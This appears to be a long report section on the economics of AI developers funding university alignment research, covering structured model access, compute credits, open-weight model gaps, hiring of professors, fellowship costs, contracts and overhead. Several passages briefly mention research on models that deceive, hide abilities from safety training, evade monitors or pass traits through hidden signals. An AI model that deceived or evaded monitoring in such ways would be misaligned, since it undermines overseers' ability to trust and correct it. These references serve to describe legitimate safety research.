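Developers have good reasons not to share their models' parameters with academics. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges their concerns about theft and misuse, but judges the interfaces they offer too limited for many kinds of research. The usual proposal is structured access, in which outsiders can run agreed procedures on a model without being able to copy it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends this for academics and cites Meta's OPT-175B as an earlier example of a model with such a programme.

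In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers get full access to a mock model and mock data. They use these to write and debug their experiment, which the developer then runs on the real model. Another option is an interface that lets researchers see activations or train the model further while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Designing a secure interface is still an open problem, because someone could reconstruct the parameters from some combinations of internal measurements.

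A developer could also bring researchers to its own offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential records under contract. Casper and colleagues argued that outside auditors might pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. On-site work is starting in AI. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's announcement that it would allow some form of embedded outside evaluators.

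This may not help universities much. An evaluator tests one company's model, often for a specific danger, whereas a professor may want to spend three years on a question that the company didn't ask. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides these into access to the model, information about it and time to study it. An academic who isn't evaluating the model for the company or a regulator probably couldn't demand any of them. *Beyond Release* also warns that if developers choose researchers by priority area, they may miss contributions that nobody foresaw.

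### Why credits are a cheaper gift than cash

Limited access to models lowers the return on a grant. In the four-developer example, a published result was worth $3 million to each company. Suppose the university could only test its idea on an open-weight model, and a developer thought there was a 50% chance that the result would hold for its own model. If checking cost the developer $500,000, the expected value of the result to that developer would fall to $1 million.

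The developer could avoid much of that loss by giving the university access, but this also costs money. If engineers, lawyers and security staff spent $300,000 worth of time setting up access for one group, a grant the size of the average Superalignment award to a university would cost the developer nearly twice as much. A developer would find it easier to justify that expense for a few testing organisations than for dozens of professors.

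Giving researchers credits takes none of this work. If a developer spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charges customers, $1,000 of credits costs it $400, or less if the machines would otherwise be idle. The researcher avoids a $1,000 bill, and the developer shares no secrets and doesn't have to negotiate over what the researcher may publish. Much the same is true of NVIDIA's computing pledge. The saving disappears if the developer has no spare capacity, because each free query then replaces one it could have sold.

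AI developers are partly responsible for the access problem. If a company withholds its models and then finds that universities can't do the research it needs, that doesn't mean universities lack the ability. The company may still be right to withhold its models, since one stolen model could cost it far more than any university project would bring in.

### What theory and open-weight models can do instead

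Theoretical research avoids the problem. Benjamin Van Roy's mathematical work for the Alignment Project, for example, doesn't require access to any developer's model parameters. A company can fund this kind of research without revealing anything, so secrecy can't explain why companies fund so little of it.

Experiments need a model, but often not the best one. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

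The gap may be larger than that. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, as Chinese companies struggle to get chips and American developers make it harder to train rival models on their outputs.

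Even nine months is short compared with a doctorate. Alignment researchers who started a project on the best closed model would probably be studying an outdated one by the time they published. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* points out that customers of a closed model may get only 60 days' notice before the developer retires it. With an open-weight model, researchers can at least keep the same copy and repeat the experiment years later.

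Running the best open-weight models is a more serious obstacle. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a report by the nonprofit Mozilla, says that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI processors, although another set-up needs only eight of NVIDIA's most powerful processors. At $3 an hour per processor, the $5,000 maximum from Google Cloud would pay for 64 processors for about 26 hours. Models that fit on a single server scored at least 10 points below the best open model on the benchmark Mozilla used, and those that fit on a single processor scored at least 23 points below. A group with one server is therefore more than Raschka's three months behind. It could pay a cloud company to host a larger model, but if the service only answers queries, the group would again have only black-box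 access.

Open-weight models suit questions about how a type of training affects models in general. A group can train one to misbehave and test whether a monitor catches it, look for the activations behind sycophancy, or check whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. According to AI Central, adapting a model to a specialised task can take just hours on one high-end processor. For questions about training data, researchers can use OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data and training code as well as the parameters. They could retrain a small version and save as many intermediate versions as they liked. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's report came with its full data recipe, so models that allow this are much rarer than models that can be downloaded.

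Findings from open models often apply to closed ones. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers had discovered several of the most serious weaknesses in GPT-4 and Claude 2 by studying open models first. But such findings have to be checked on each closed model, and some questions can't be answered with an open one. Only a developer, or someone it gives access to, can find out which step of its private training made its model deceptive, how often the model misleads real customers, or whether the company's own monitoring would detect this. They are also the only ones who can study a failure that first appears in a model more capable than any yet released. To answer these questions, a university needs the developer's cooperation as well as its money.

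## Hiring researchers instead of funding their universities

A developer can give a professor access to unreleased models and internal records by hiring the professor, because employees' contracts oblige them to keep the company's secrets. A manager can also move employees to a more urgent project at any time, whereas a professor with a grant has to find projects that students can publish under their own names. Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, computing power and a budget, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on academics who move to AI companies.

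Funding a university makes more sense than hiring its researchers when an idea will probably fail. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) advises academics to try methods that theory suggests shouldn't work, because researchers at large company laboratories have incentives to stick to what is likely to succeed. Neural networks were once such a method. A typical university group has a professor, a few doctoral students and perhaps a few dozen graphics processors, so a failed project there costs little.

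A developer that hires researchers also benefits from university training it did not pay for. If a company supports a doctoral student for five years, a rival that gave the university nothing can still make the graduate a better offer.

### Where AI researchers work

In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhDs went to industry and 41.6% to academia. By 2022, 70.7% went to industry and 20% to academia, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by 爱范儿. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) puts the private sector's share at 70% in 2023. Industry's share may have levelled off, but most of the students a developer could fund are likely to leave universities anyway.

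Those figures cover only first jobs. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021 by linking their publications to the Census Bureau's employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. The study counts any employer other than a university or college as industry, including hospitals and probably some nonprofit institutes.

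Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to leave universities for industry. The earnings of the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, at 2015 prices, while those of the best-paid 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Universities have little hope of closing that gap, and Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that they shouldn't try.

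Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced researchers' careers through the employers listed on their papers. They started with 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and kept the 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years. About 8% had moved from academia to industry, and 3% had worked in industry throughout. These shares are far lower than those in the Census data, partly because a study based on papers loses track of researchers who join a company and stop publishing.

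The study also found that deep learning researchers (who work on many-layered neural networks) and highly cited researchers were more likely to move to industry. Among researchers who left one of the top five universities in the Nature Index, a ranking of scientific output, for another job, a quarter went to industry. A follow-up by Jurowetzki, Hain and others, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), likewise found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry.

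Publishing may help companies find recruits. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare authors with papers accepted by a leading AI conference to similar authors with rejected papers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company within the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. A developer can therefore rely on universities to train researchers and on conferences to identify the best of them, and pay only for those it hires.

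None of these studies separates alignment researchers from other researchers, and their data end by 2021. Academics have continued to move to companies since then. *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), an Italian summary of an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind together employed more than 80 current and former professors by July 2026.

### What students lose when a professor leaves

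Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. To see what happened to students, they studied 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups.

Fewer students founded AI companies when more tenured professors had left their university four to six years before they graduated. An increase of one standard deviation in departures, a typical difference between universities or years, went with nearly 5% fewer founders. The start-ups also raised about 20% less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million from the average. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect, and neither did departures of untenured professors.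 Gofman and Jin's explanation for the timing is that students who arrive after a professor has left never learn from that professor, whereas those already enrolled have learned something.

Their other results support this. The losses were larger when the professor worked on deep learning or came from a top-ten computer science department, and start-ups in other kinds of information technology did not suffer. The affected universities still attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships as before, so the best applicants don't seem to have gone elsewhere.

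Founding a company is a poor measure of alignment research. But if the explanation is right, it should apply to any specialised subject that students learn mainly from a few professors, as alignment still is at most universities. A developer that hires one of those professors gains a researcher immediately, but four or more years later there are fewer trained researchers for all the developers and universities that want to hire them.

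### Joint appointments and leave

A professor can also work for a company without resigning. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time, so they could go on teaching and supervising students. Of the professors Sternlicht interviewed, Anasse Bari of New York University thought this had become rarer because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment, but others had seen no change.

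Using Census data, Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. These figures can't settle the matter because they leave out most consulting and end before the period the professors were arguing about.

Other academics take leave. *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review, reports that Jacob Tsimerman, Chad Jones and Anton Korinek are on leave from their universities. Tsimerman, a mathematician, joined OpenAI's safety division, and Jones and Korinek, both economists, joined Anthropic. A professor on leave may return, but until then the university has to find someone else to teach their courses. According to De Agostini, some universities have cancelled courses because they had nobody to teach them.

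### Fellowships and internships at developers

Developers also hire people for a few months at a time. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs several cohorts a year, is the largest such program in alignment whose detailed terms are public. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months of full-time research, about $15,000 a month for computing, and mentoring from its own researchers. Fellows could work in a shared office in Berkeley or London. Constellation, a separate organisation, handles recruitment and runs the Berkeley office.

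Applicants must program well in Python but don't need a doctorate or published research, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice about the cohort due to start in January 2027. By then the programme had added tracks in security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine learning systems, and economics and policy, so not every fellow works on safety. Anthropic doesn't give the number of places in its terms.

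The results look good for such a short programme. Anthropic reports that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers, although the University of Chicago's student listing, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives that figure for a single earlier cohort. In one fellowship project, on "subliminal learning", researchers found that a language model can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data it generates. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts.

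Fellows mostly use open-weight models and the access to commercial models that any customer can buy. A university group could therefore do much of this research too, so confidential access can't be Anthropic's main reason for running the programme itself. Mentoring and recruitment are better explanations, because the mentors can steer each project towards the company's priorities and Anthropic can see how someone works before offering them a job.

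The terms include no payment to a fellow's university. A doctoral student would normally have to take leave, because the fellowship requires 40 hours a week for four months. If the university stopped paying the student's stipend during that time, it would save about $13,000, but the professor would lose a member of the group, who might not return.

OpenAI's five-month safety fellowship, the closest equivalent, also supports individuals, as does Google's student researcher scheme, which is much like an internship. A student may return from any of these programs with useful experience, but the professor gets no money to hire another student.

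### The price of a fellow and of a doctoral student

Filling one fellowship place for a year, with three fellows in turn, costs far more than funding a doctoral student for a year. Sternlicht puts a typical doctoral stipend at about $40,000 a year. The table adds an assumed $35,000 for tuition and benefits, and $75,000 for computing and other research costs, the amount OpenAI included in its 2024 student fellowships. The total excludes university overhead, on the assumption that the company's money is a gift from which the university takes none.

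| Cost for one year | Doctoral student | Anthropic safety fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $40,000 | $200,200 |
| Tuition and benefits | $35,000 (assumed) | Benefits not published |
| Computing and research costs | $75,000 | $180,000 for computing alone |
| Total | $150,000 | $380,200 |

A developer could pay for two and a half students for what the fellow costs. The difference is probably larger, because the fellow's total leaves out office space, recruitment and the mentor's time. Stephen McAleese puts the cost of an employee at OpenAI or Anthropic at $600,000 a year. If a mentor who cost that much spent a tenth of the year on the fellow, it would add $60,000. By contrast, the university already pays most of the salary of the professor who supervises the student.

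Much of the difference comes from computing. If the student also had $180,000 for computing, the total would be $255,000. Overhead of 50% on all of it would raise that to $382,500, almost exactly the cost of the fellow. The two options could therefore cost a developer about the same if its research needed a lot of computing and the university charged full overhead.

Fellows produce papers quickly, but probably not cheaply. The three projects that Anthropic highlights each had two fellows. If that is typical and 80% of fellows contribute to one paper, a place filled all year yields about 1.2 papers, at roughly $317,000 each. A student who costs $150,000 a year and produces one paper every two years would cost about the same per paper. This comparison ignores the quality of the papers, and a new student may take a year or more to produce anything useful.

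The fellowship's advantage is that it lets the company commit little money at a time. After four months, which cost about $127,000, Anthropic can offer the fellow a job, extend the fellowship or let it end. Supporting a student for five years would cost $750,000 at the rate in the table. Because AI changes so fast, a manager might reasonably pay more per year to avoid promising money for 2031.

Developers pay even more for experienced academics. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* describes two programmes that will run from 12 January to 8 May 2027 and pay between $100,000 and $167,000. The science and engineering fellows need a doctorate and several years of experience, for example in a postdoctoral or faculty post. The conceptual reasoning fellows, in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law, can still be finishing a doctorate.

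These posts are for building tests and datasets that show where Claude, Anthropic's model, falls short of an expert, not for alignment research. Business Today reports that the work of more than 20 fellows in an earlier pilot already informs Claude's training. But the pay is a good guide to what a developer will spend on academic expertise that improves its product. It works out at $300,000 to $500,000 a year, two to three times the average professor's salary of $155,000 that Sternlicht gives. Four months of that pay would cover a doctoral student's stipend for two and a half to four years.

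### Whether hiring helps universities

The prospect of a well-paid job at an AI developer probably draws some students to doctoral programmes, and a few of them may stay to teach. The University of Chicago's computer science department told Sternlicht that applications for its doctoral programme had risen by about 12% in a few years, and that it wanted to hire more faculty to meet the demand. The number of new AI-related doctorates in the United States grew by about 20% between 2014 and 2022, to 4,854. Johns Hopkins is planning for 750 doctoral students and more than 100 new faculty in AI, data science and related engineering.

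Universities could also gain when researchers come back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a cycle in which academics learn things in industry and later teach them to students. His comments appear in 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. But Gonzalez expected most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it would be hard to give up the companies' resources and return to working with students who have very little equipment. The Census data suggest that at most about 30% of those who leave return within five years. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found a substantial flow from industry back to academia, though more researchers were moving the other way.

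Hiring reduces publication much more. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with similar researchers who moved between universities, to help rule out the effects of changing jobs. Three years after moving, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year and obtained about six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues estimated that moves to top technology companies reduced the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and another 2,000 in the rest of computer science.

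The papers that researchers do publish after moving to industry can be influential. Jurowetzki and colleagues matched researchers who moved to industry with similar ones who stayed in academia and compared their citations. Those who moved gained about 8 percentile points in the citation rankings at first, then lost 0.7 points a year, so the advantage would last about a decade.

Company hiring may hurt alignment less than other subjects. De Agostini notes that what AI companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than what their best models can do, and most of Anthropic's fellows produced papers. An alignment researcher who joins a developer may therefore publish more than one would expect from the average for all AI researchers. But students would still lose a supervisor, and the company could decide which results to keep private.

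Companies have occasionally given universities money when hiring their staff. *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, a Korean article on the competition for researchers, gives three examples. Google donated $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's research group at Toronto in 2013, shortly before announcing that it had bought the company Hinton had founded with two students. When DeepMind hired seven people from two Oxford start-ups in 2014, it gave the university millions of dollars for research, and three professors kept joint posts. After Apple bought a start-up founded by Carlos Guestrin, a professor at the University of Washington, the university gained a $1 million endowed chair in his name.

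These sums are large for university alignment funding. The Oxford money may have exceeded the $2.5 million in corporate cash that reached all university alignment groups in 2025. If developers made such payments routinely, hiring could become a significant source of funding for the departments that lose people. 张 mentions no such payment in the account of the professors who left in 2026.

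## University contracts, overheads and careers

A developer can hire a professor by persuading only the professor, but to fund the professor's research under a contract, it has to agree with the university on who owns the results, when the group may publish them and how much overhead the developer pays. Negotiations commonly take three to six months, and overhead can use up more than a third of the money. Because a gift avoids most of these problems, they are a better explanation for companies' preference for small gifts than for the scarcity of company money for alignment research.

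### From first contact to a signed contract

If a developer offers a university $1 million to find out whether a model's activations reveal when it is deceiving its users, the professor and the company's researchers may agree on the experiments within a week, but the contract will take longer. In January 2022, UIDP, a membership organisation for universities and companies, asked 64 representatives in its *1-Minute Survey* how long it takes to get from first contact to a signed research agreement. The most common answer was three to six months (44%), while 22% said less than three months and 19% said ten months or more.

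Among university respondents, 71% put the average at six months or less, while 54% of company respondents put it at seven months or more. Only about 13 of the 64 respondents worked for companies, and all the answers were best estimates.

Records from one university suggest that its sponsored programs office accounts for little of the delay. Penn State's *Office of Sponsored Programs Processing Times* gives a median of 14 days for industry contracts in the year to June 2026. However, this excludes the time before the agreement reaches the office, when much of the discussion takes place. Confidentiality agreements, which companies often want before they discuss anything sensitive, took 41 days, and agreements to use an outsider's data took 51. A project on a developer's private data could need all three, which would take 106 days if they were handled one after another at those speeds.

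Iowa State University (2018) tells its researchers that long delays usually occur on the company's side, and that negotiations take longer when they start from the company's contract. As a university, it may be biased on this point. Delays have also occurred on the university's side at MIT, where staff checking whether a project depends on earlier MIT inventions have had to wait for professors to answer their questions.

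A company can save time by accepting the university's standard terms. The University of Houston's *Sponsored Research Agreement* explains that this removes most of the negotiation, while changes to the intellectual property terms can make negotiation even longer. Standard agreements have existed for many years, but UIDP's *The Contracting Conundrum* (2024) still describes contracting as contentious.

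### Ownership and the right to publish

US universities normally own the patents on their researchers' inventions and offer the sponsor a licence. MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research* explains that the parties can't set the royalty in advance because US tax rules require it to reflect the patent's market value when the patent becomes available. That uncertainty could put off a drug company, whose profits may depend on one patent.

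It should matter less to an AI developer funding alignment research, because that research is more likely to produce a training method, some code and a paper. For software that a project delivers, MIT lets the sponsor choose a free, non-exclusive licence that covers commercial use. The developer in the example could therefore use the group's deception detector in its products without paying again, but it couldn't stop rivals from reading the paper and building their own.

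Model contracts usually let the company read a paper before the group submits it, so that the company can check for its own confidential information and anything worth patenting. A model agreement from the Massachusetts eHealth Institute (2022) gives the company 30 days for this, and a further 30 or 60 if it wants to file a patent. The National Academies suggest 45 days. The template used at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI, 2019) allows 60 days and then up to 75 more.

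Those 135 days would exceed the 90-day limit that Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969, last revised in 2016) normally sets on such delays. Each of the main machine learning conferences takes submissions only once a year, so a student could easily miss one during a delay of four and a half months.

A developer that fears an embarrassing result can't pay a university for the right to block publication. Brown University refuses money for any project in which the researcher would need the sponsor's permission to publish. Penn State refuses publication restrictions except on classified and export-controlled projects, and Stanford won't sign a contract if it has reason to expect the sponsor to try to suppress a paper or change its substance. Company money can still affect which questions researchers ask.

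### Confidential material and foreign students

Stanford's rules on secrecy are a bigger obstacle to alignment research than its rules on publication. Stanford generally refuses secret projects, including any that depend so heavily on confidential data that a group member without access couldn't "participate fully in all of the intellectually significant portions" of the work. A three-year study of the activations of one unreleased model would probably count as secret. Read literally, the rule would exclude the study even if the developer gave every group member access.

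The developer and the professor could redesign the project to fit. The students could develop the detector on an open-weight model and publish it, and the developer could then run it on the private model and report how well it worked. Stanford allows a company to supply some confidential information and to check that a paper doesn't reveal it. But the developer would learn less about its own model this way, and learning about that model may have been its reason for paying.

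Limits on who may take part cause similar problems. A developer worried about theft might want only US citizens to handle its model, but many doctoral students in American AI groups come from other countries. Stanford University asks staff, in its contract checklist, to look for any clause that restricts participation by citizenship or country of origin. Its *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* also rules out accepting export-controlled information for ordinary research if the restrictions would put a foreign member of the group at a disadvantage.

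### From signature to first result

If the developer and the professor start talking in January 2027 and take six months to agree on a contract, they will sign in July. Iowa State then takes about three days at most to open an account once everyone has signed. Finding someone to do the work takes longer, because American doctoral programmes usually make their offers in the spring for students who start in the autumn. The professor will have missed the 2027 intake, so a new student would start in autumn 2028, some 20 months after the first conversation, and might have a first result in 2029.

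The professor can save a year or more by hiring a postdoctoral researcher or moving a current student onto the project. Even so, Anthropic's January 2027 fellows will finish their four-month fellowships before the university signs the contract.

### What overhead does to $1 million

American universities negotiate overhead rates with the federal government, and many charge companies the same or a similar rate. MIT's rate is 62% for fiscal year 2026 and, provisionally, for 2027, and it also applies to industry-sponsored research, according to MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. Stanford's rate for 2026 is 54%, according to Stanford University's *Rates* (2021). Berkeley's is 60.5%, according to the University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025). The University of California, San Francisco has a 64% rate specifically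 for research that companies sponsor, according to UCSF's *State of California/UC Rates*.

The university charges overhead as a percentage of the direct costs of the research, such as salaries and travel. At a 60% rate, every dollar of research costs the company $1.60, so a $1 million contract covers $625,000 of research and $375,000 of overhead.

| How the company provides $1 million | Charge | Left for research |
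|---|---|---|
| Contract at 60% | $375,000 | $625,000 |
| Contract at MIT's 62% | $383,000 | $617,000 |
| Contract at Stanford's 54% | $351,000 | $649,000 |
| Contract at Berkeley's 60.5% | $377,000 | $623,000 |
| Research gift at Berkeley, with a 10.5% charge | $105,000 | $895,000 |
| Gift with a 5% charge | $50,000 | $950,000 |

To get $950,000 of research through a contract with 60% overhead, the company would have to pay $1.52 million. The 5% charge on gifts is fairly low for research, though. UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) sets 5% for ordinary gifts but 10.5% for gifts that support a professor's research.

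The table also overstates overhead, because universities usually exempt some costs from it. On federal awards, MIT charges no overhead on tuition, equipment or most of the money it passes on to other institutions. If a $1 million contract had the same exemptions and $250,000 of it paid for tuition and a server, the 62% rate would apply only to the other direct costs, leaving $713,000 for research and $287,000 for overhead. MIT (2026) reports a similar share for federal research, with indirect costs taking 29 cents of each dollar spent on campus.

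MIT doesn't list cloud computing among the expenses exempt from overhead. A company that pays for $100,000 of it under a contract could therefore owe another $62,000 in overhead, which it can avoid by giving the research group cloud credits instead.

Overhead pays for things the research needs. About 19 of MIT's 29 cents go to buildings and equipment, and the rest to services such as data systems and grant administration. A research group funded by a company's gift uses the same buildings but is charged less overhead, so the university covers part of the project's cost with money from elsewhere.

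### What a gift cannot require

At Berkeley, a research gift has to be irrevocable and come without contractual requirements. Under Harvard University's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards*, a donor can support a general or even a specific area, but doesn't prescribe the work plan or receive deliverables. Progress reports are general, and the donor would find it very hard to get the money back if the professor lost interest.

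Harvard also describes a gift as something that doesn't serve the funder's main business purpose. This gives developers an incentive to fund alignment research that is less directly useful to them, because the more directly a project would improve a developer's model, the more it looks like sponsored research, which carries full overhead. A developer can easily give money for the general study of deception in language models, but it needs a contract if it wants someone to test its next model by March.

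Since a company can't enforce anything when it makes a gift, it makes sense to give a small amount, see what the professor does with it and give more if the work is good. Gifts also suit small sums because a contract takes months to negotiate whether it is worth $75,000 or $5 million.

According to the University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025), Amazon Research Awards are typically worth $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, plus credits for Amazon's cloud, and Amazon claims no rights to the results. Boston University's *Funding Opportunity* adds that Amazon encourages recipients to publish and to release their code. Applicants to the autumn 2025 round had until 12 November to apply and could expect an answer in February.

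Even gifts, such as Amazon Research Awards, involve some paperwork. Caltech tells its researchers to leave overhead out of their budgets for these awards, while the University of Washington (*Amazon Research Awards*, 2026) tells its researchers to include the university's gift charge and not to sign Amazon's letter themselves.

An award of $75,000 would cover a doctoral student's stipend, tuition and benefits for about one of the five years the student needs funding. Still, Amazon has a working system for giving academics cash without a long negotiation. Alignment was not one of its seven categories for spring 2026, although some alignment projects might fit under "Agentic AI". Other developers could copy the system and add an alignment category, so contracts and overhead can't be the main reason they haven't done so.

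### The US dispute over federal overhead

In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal biomedical research, announced that it would pay universities no more than 15% for overhead. At that rate, a $1 million grant would leave about $870,000 for research. A federal court permanently blocked the policy in April 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The administration did not appeal again (FABBS, *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*, 2026). A court also ruled against the Defense Department's cap (Setty, *DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee Award In Grant Cap Case*, 2026).

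Congress kept the existing system for 2026, but the dispute is now about which costs the government will cover. In May the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants. The university associations COGR, AAU and APLU (2026) found that these would leave negotiated rates alone but disallow some of the costs universities now recover. Grants would also cover conference attendance only if the agency had expressly approved it, which would be a nuisance for computer scientists, who publish much of their best work at conferences.

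Congress has barred the budget office from finalising the rules through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations have complained that other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, are trying to make similar changes anyway.

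This could affect companies, although it doesn't set what they pay. A university that recovers less from the government has less to spend on the costs that gifts leave uncovered, and might raise its gift charges. It also has more reason to seek money from companies. Stanford OTL's *Targeted Changes Creating Big Impact* reports that sponsored research agreements brought in $97 million in the 2025 fiscal year, up more than 20% from the year before. It presents industry as a strong source of research money while federal support is uncertain.

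### How much university research business pays for

Companies pay for a small part of university research in every field. In fiscal year 2024 they funded $6.4 billion of the $117.6 billion that American universities spent on research and development, or 5.4%. In computer and information sciences they funded $188 million of $3.96 billion, or 4.8%, while the federal government paid for about two-thirds. These figures come from NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, the newest results of the National Science Foundation's survey. Business funding grew by 2.1% that year and federal funding by 8.4%, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending*.

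The true business share is probably higher, because universities record many gifts elsewhere on the form. It would rise to 7.5% if everything that computer science departments entered under "all other sources" came from companies.

Alignment may be close to this average. The central estimate of cash from developers and OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025 was $2.5 million. Nobody publishes the total universities received for alignment research, but it was plausibly about $52 million, which would make the $2.5 million 4.8% of it. Universities would have received about $52 million if they got a tenth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year, all $10 million from Schmidt Sciences and the $2.5 million. Including government grants would lower the companies' share, and including unannounced company gifts would raise it.

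Companies also spend little of their research budgets at universities. In another UIDP survey, fewer than a third of companies said they spent 1% to 2% of their research and development money with university partners, and none said they spent more. By comparison, $2.5 million is about 8% of Stephen McAleese's estimate of what developers spend on their own safety research, though that estimate is old and probably far too low. The university share would fall below 2% only if developers were spending more than $125 million.

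Much of the gap therefore seems to follow the general pattern, so explanations that apply only to alignment, such as a fear of embarrassing findings, may explain less of it than they first appear to. OpenAI's larger offers to researchers in other fields are consistent with this, because those fields are also much larger. However, the comparison favors developers in one respect, because all of the $2.5 million came through a charity or a pooled fund and the survey would probably count none of it as business funding.

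### Careers in alignment research

Alignment seems to have become a more respectable academic subject since 2015, though the evidence is indirect. In 2015, about 300 applicants sought the Future of Life Institute's first grants, which also covered law and economics. Ten years later, more than 800 applied to the Alignment Project for work on alignment alone. The head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department advises the project. But applications may have risen partly because the Alignment Project offered far more money and AI research had grown enormously. Professors may also apply for alignment money even if the colleagues who vote on their tenure think no better of the subject.

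Academic careers favor some kinds of alignment work over others. Togelius and Yannakakis point out that doctoral students have to graduate within a few years and need several first-author papers to get a job. A large project may occupy a team for years and produce a paper with only one first author. It also needs a lot of software engineering, which academics tend not to regard as AI research. These pressures discourage academics from building a monitoring system for AI agents, for example, even if a developer would find it more useful than another paper.

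Interpretability fits much better, because a student working alone can study an open-weight model and publish the results. Togelius and Yannakakis list options for academics who can't afford to train large models, including looking for the mechanisms inside public models and finding ways to break those models.

Togelius and Yannakakis also see an opening in research that would look bad for a company. A professor doesn't answer to shareholders, so could train a model to deceive people and publish the results. Some developers have published work of this kind too, despite the risk to their reputations. Academics who choose a subject outside the mainstream risk having their papers rejected by the leading conferences. Togelius and Yannakakis took that risk with AI for video games and did well, but they acknowledge that they now have tenure. Their essay is about academic AI in general and draws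 on their own experience and conversations with worried colleagues, so it can't show how common these problems are in alignment.

Confidential work for a developer is especially risky for researchers without tenure. Stanford does not accept secret dissertations, and under its policy, committees deciding on appointments and promotions should not consider work that some of their members can't examine. An assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure. One who spent two of them studying a developer's unreleased model, and could publish little of what they found, would have almost no publications from a third of that time, while two years of work on an open-weight model could produce several papers.

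## Company money and the independence of research

Even a professor with tenure and a simple contract may hesitate to take a developer's money, because readers might trust the research less. According to Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, people believe what universities publish partly because of the norm that scholars produce and check it independently of political and commercial power, through practices such as peer review and open methods. That trust is fragile, and a university can lose it even if no one has changed a result.

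The norm matters especially for alignment because many findings are judgments about the funder's own product. If a professor reports that a developer's training method makes its models more honest, the developer can quote the paper to customers and regulators.

Most of the professors whose funding has been traced have accepted company money at some point, so refusal on principle probably explains little of the shortage. There is no good evidence yet that company money has distorted alignment research at universities, though it easily could.

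### How money can shape research

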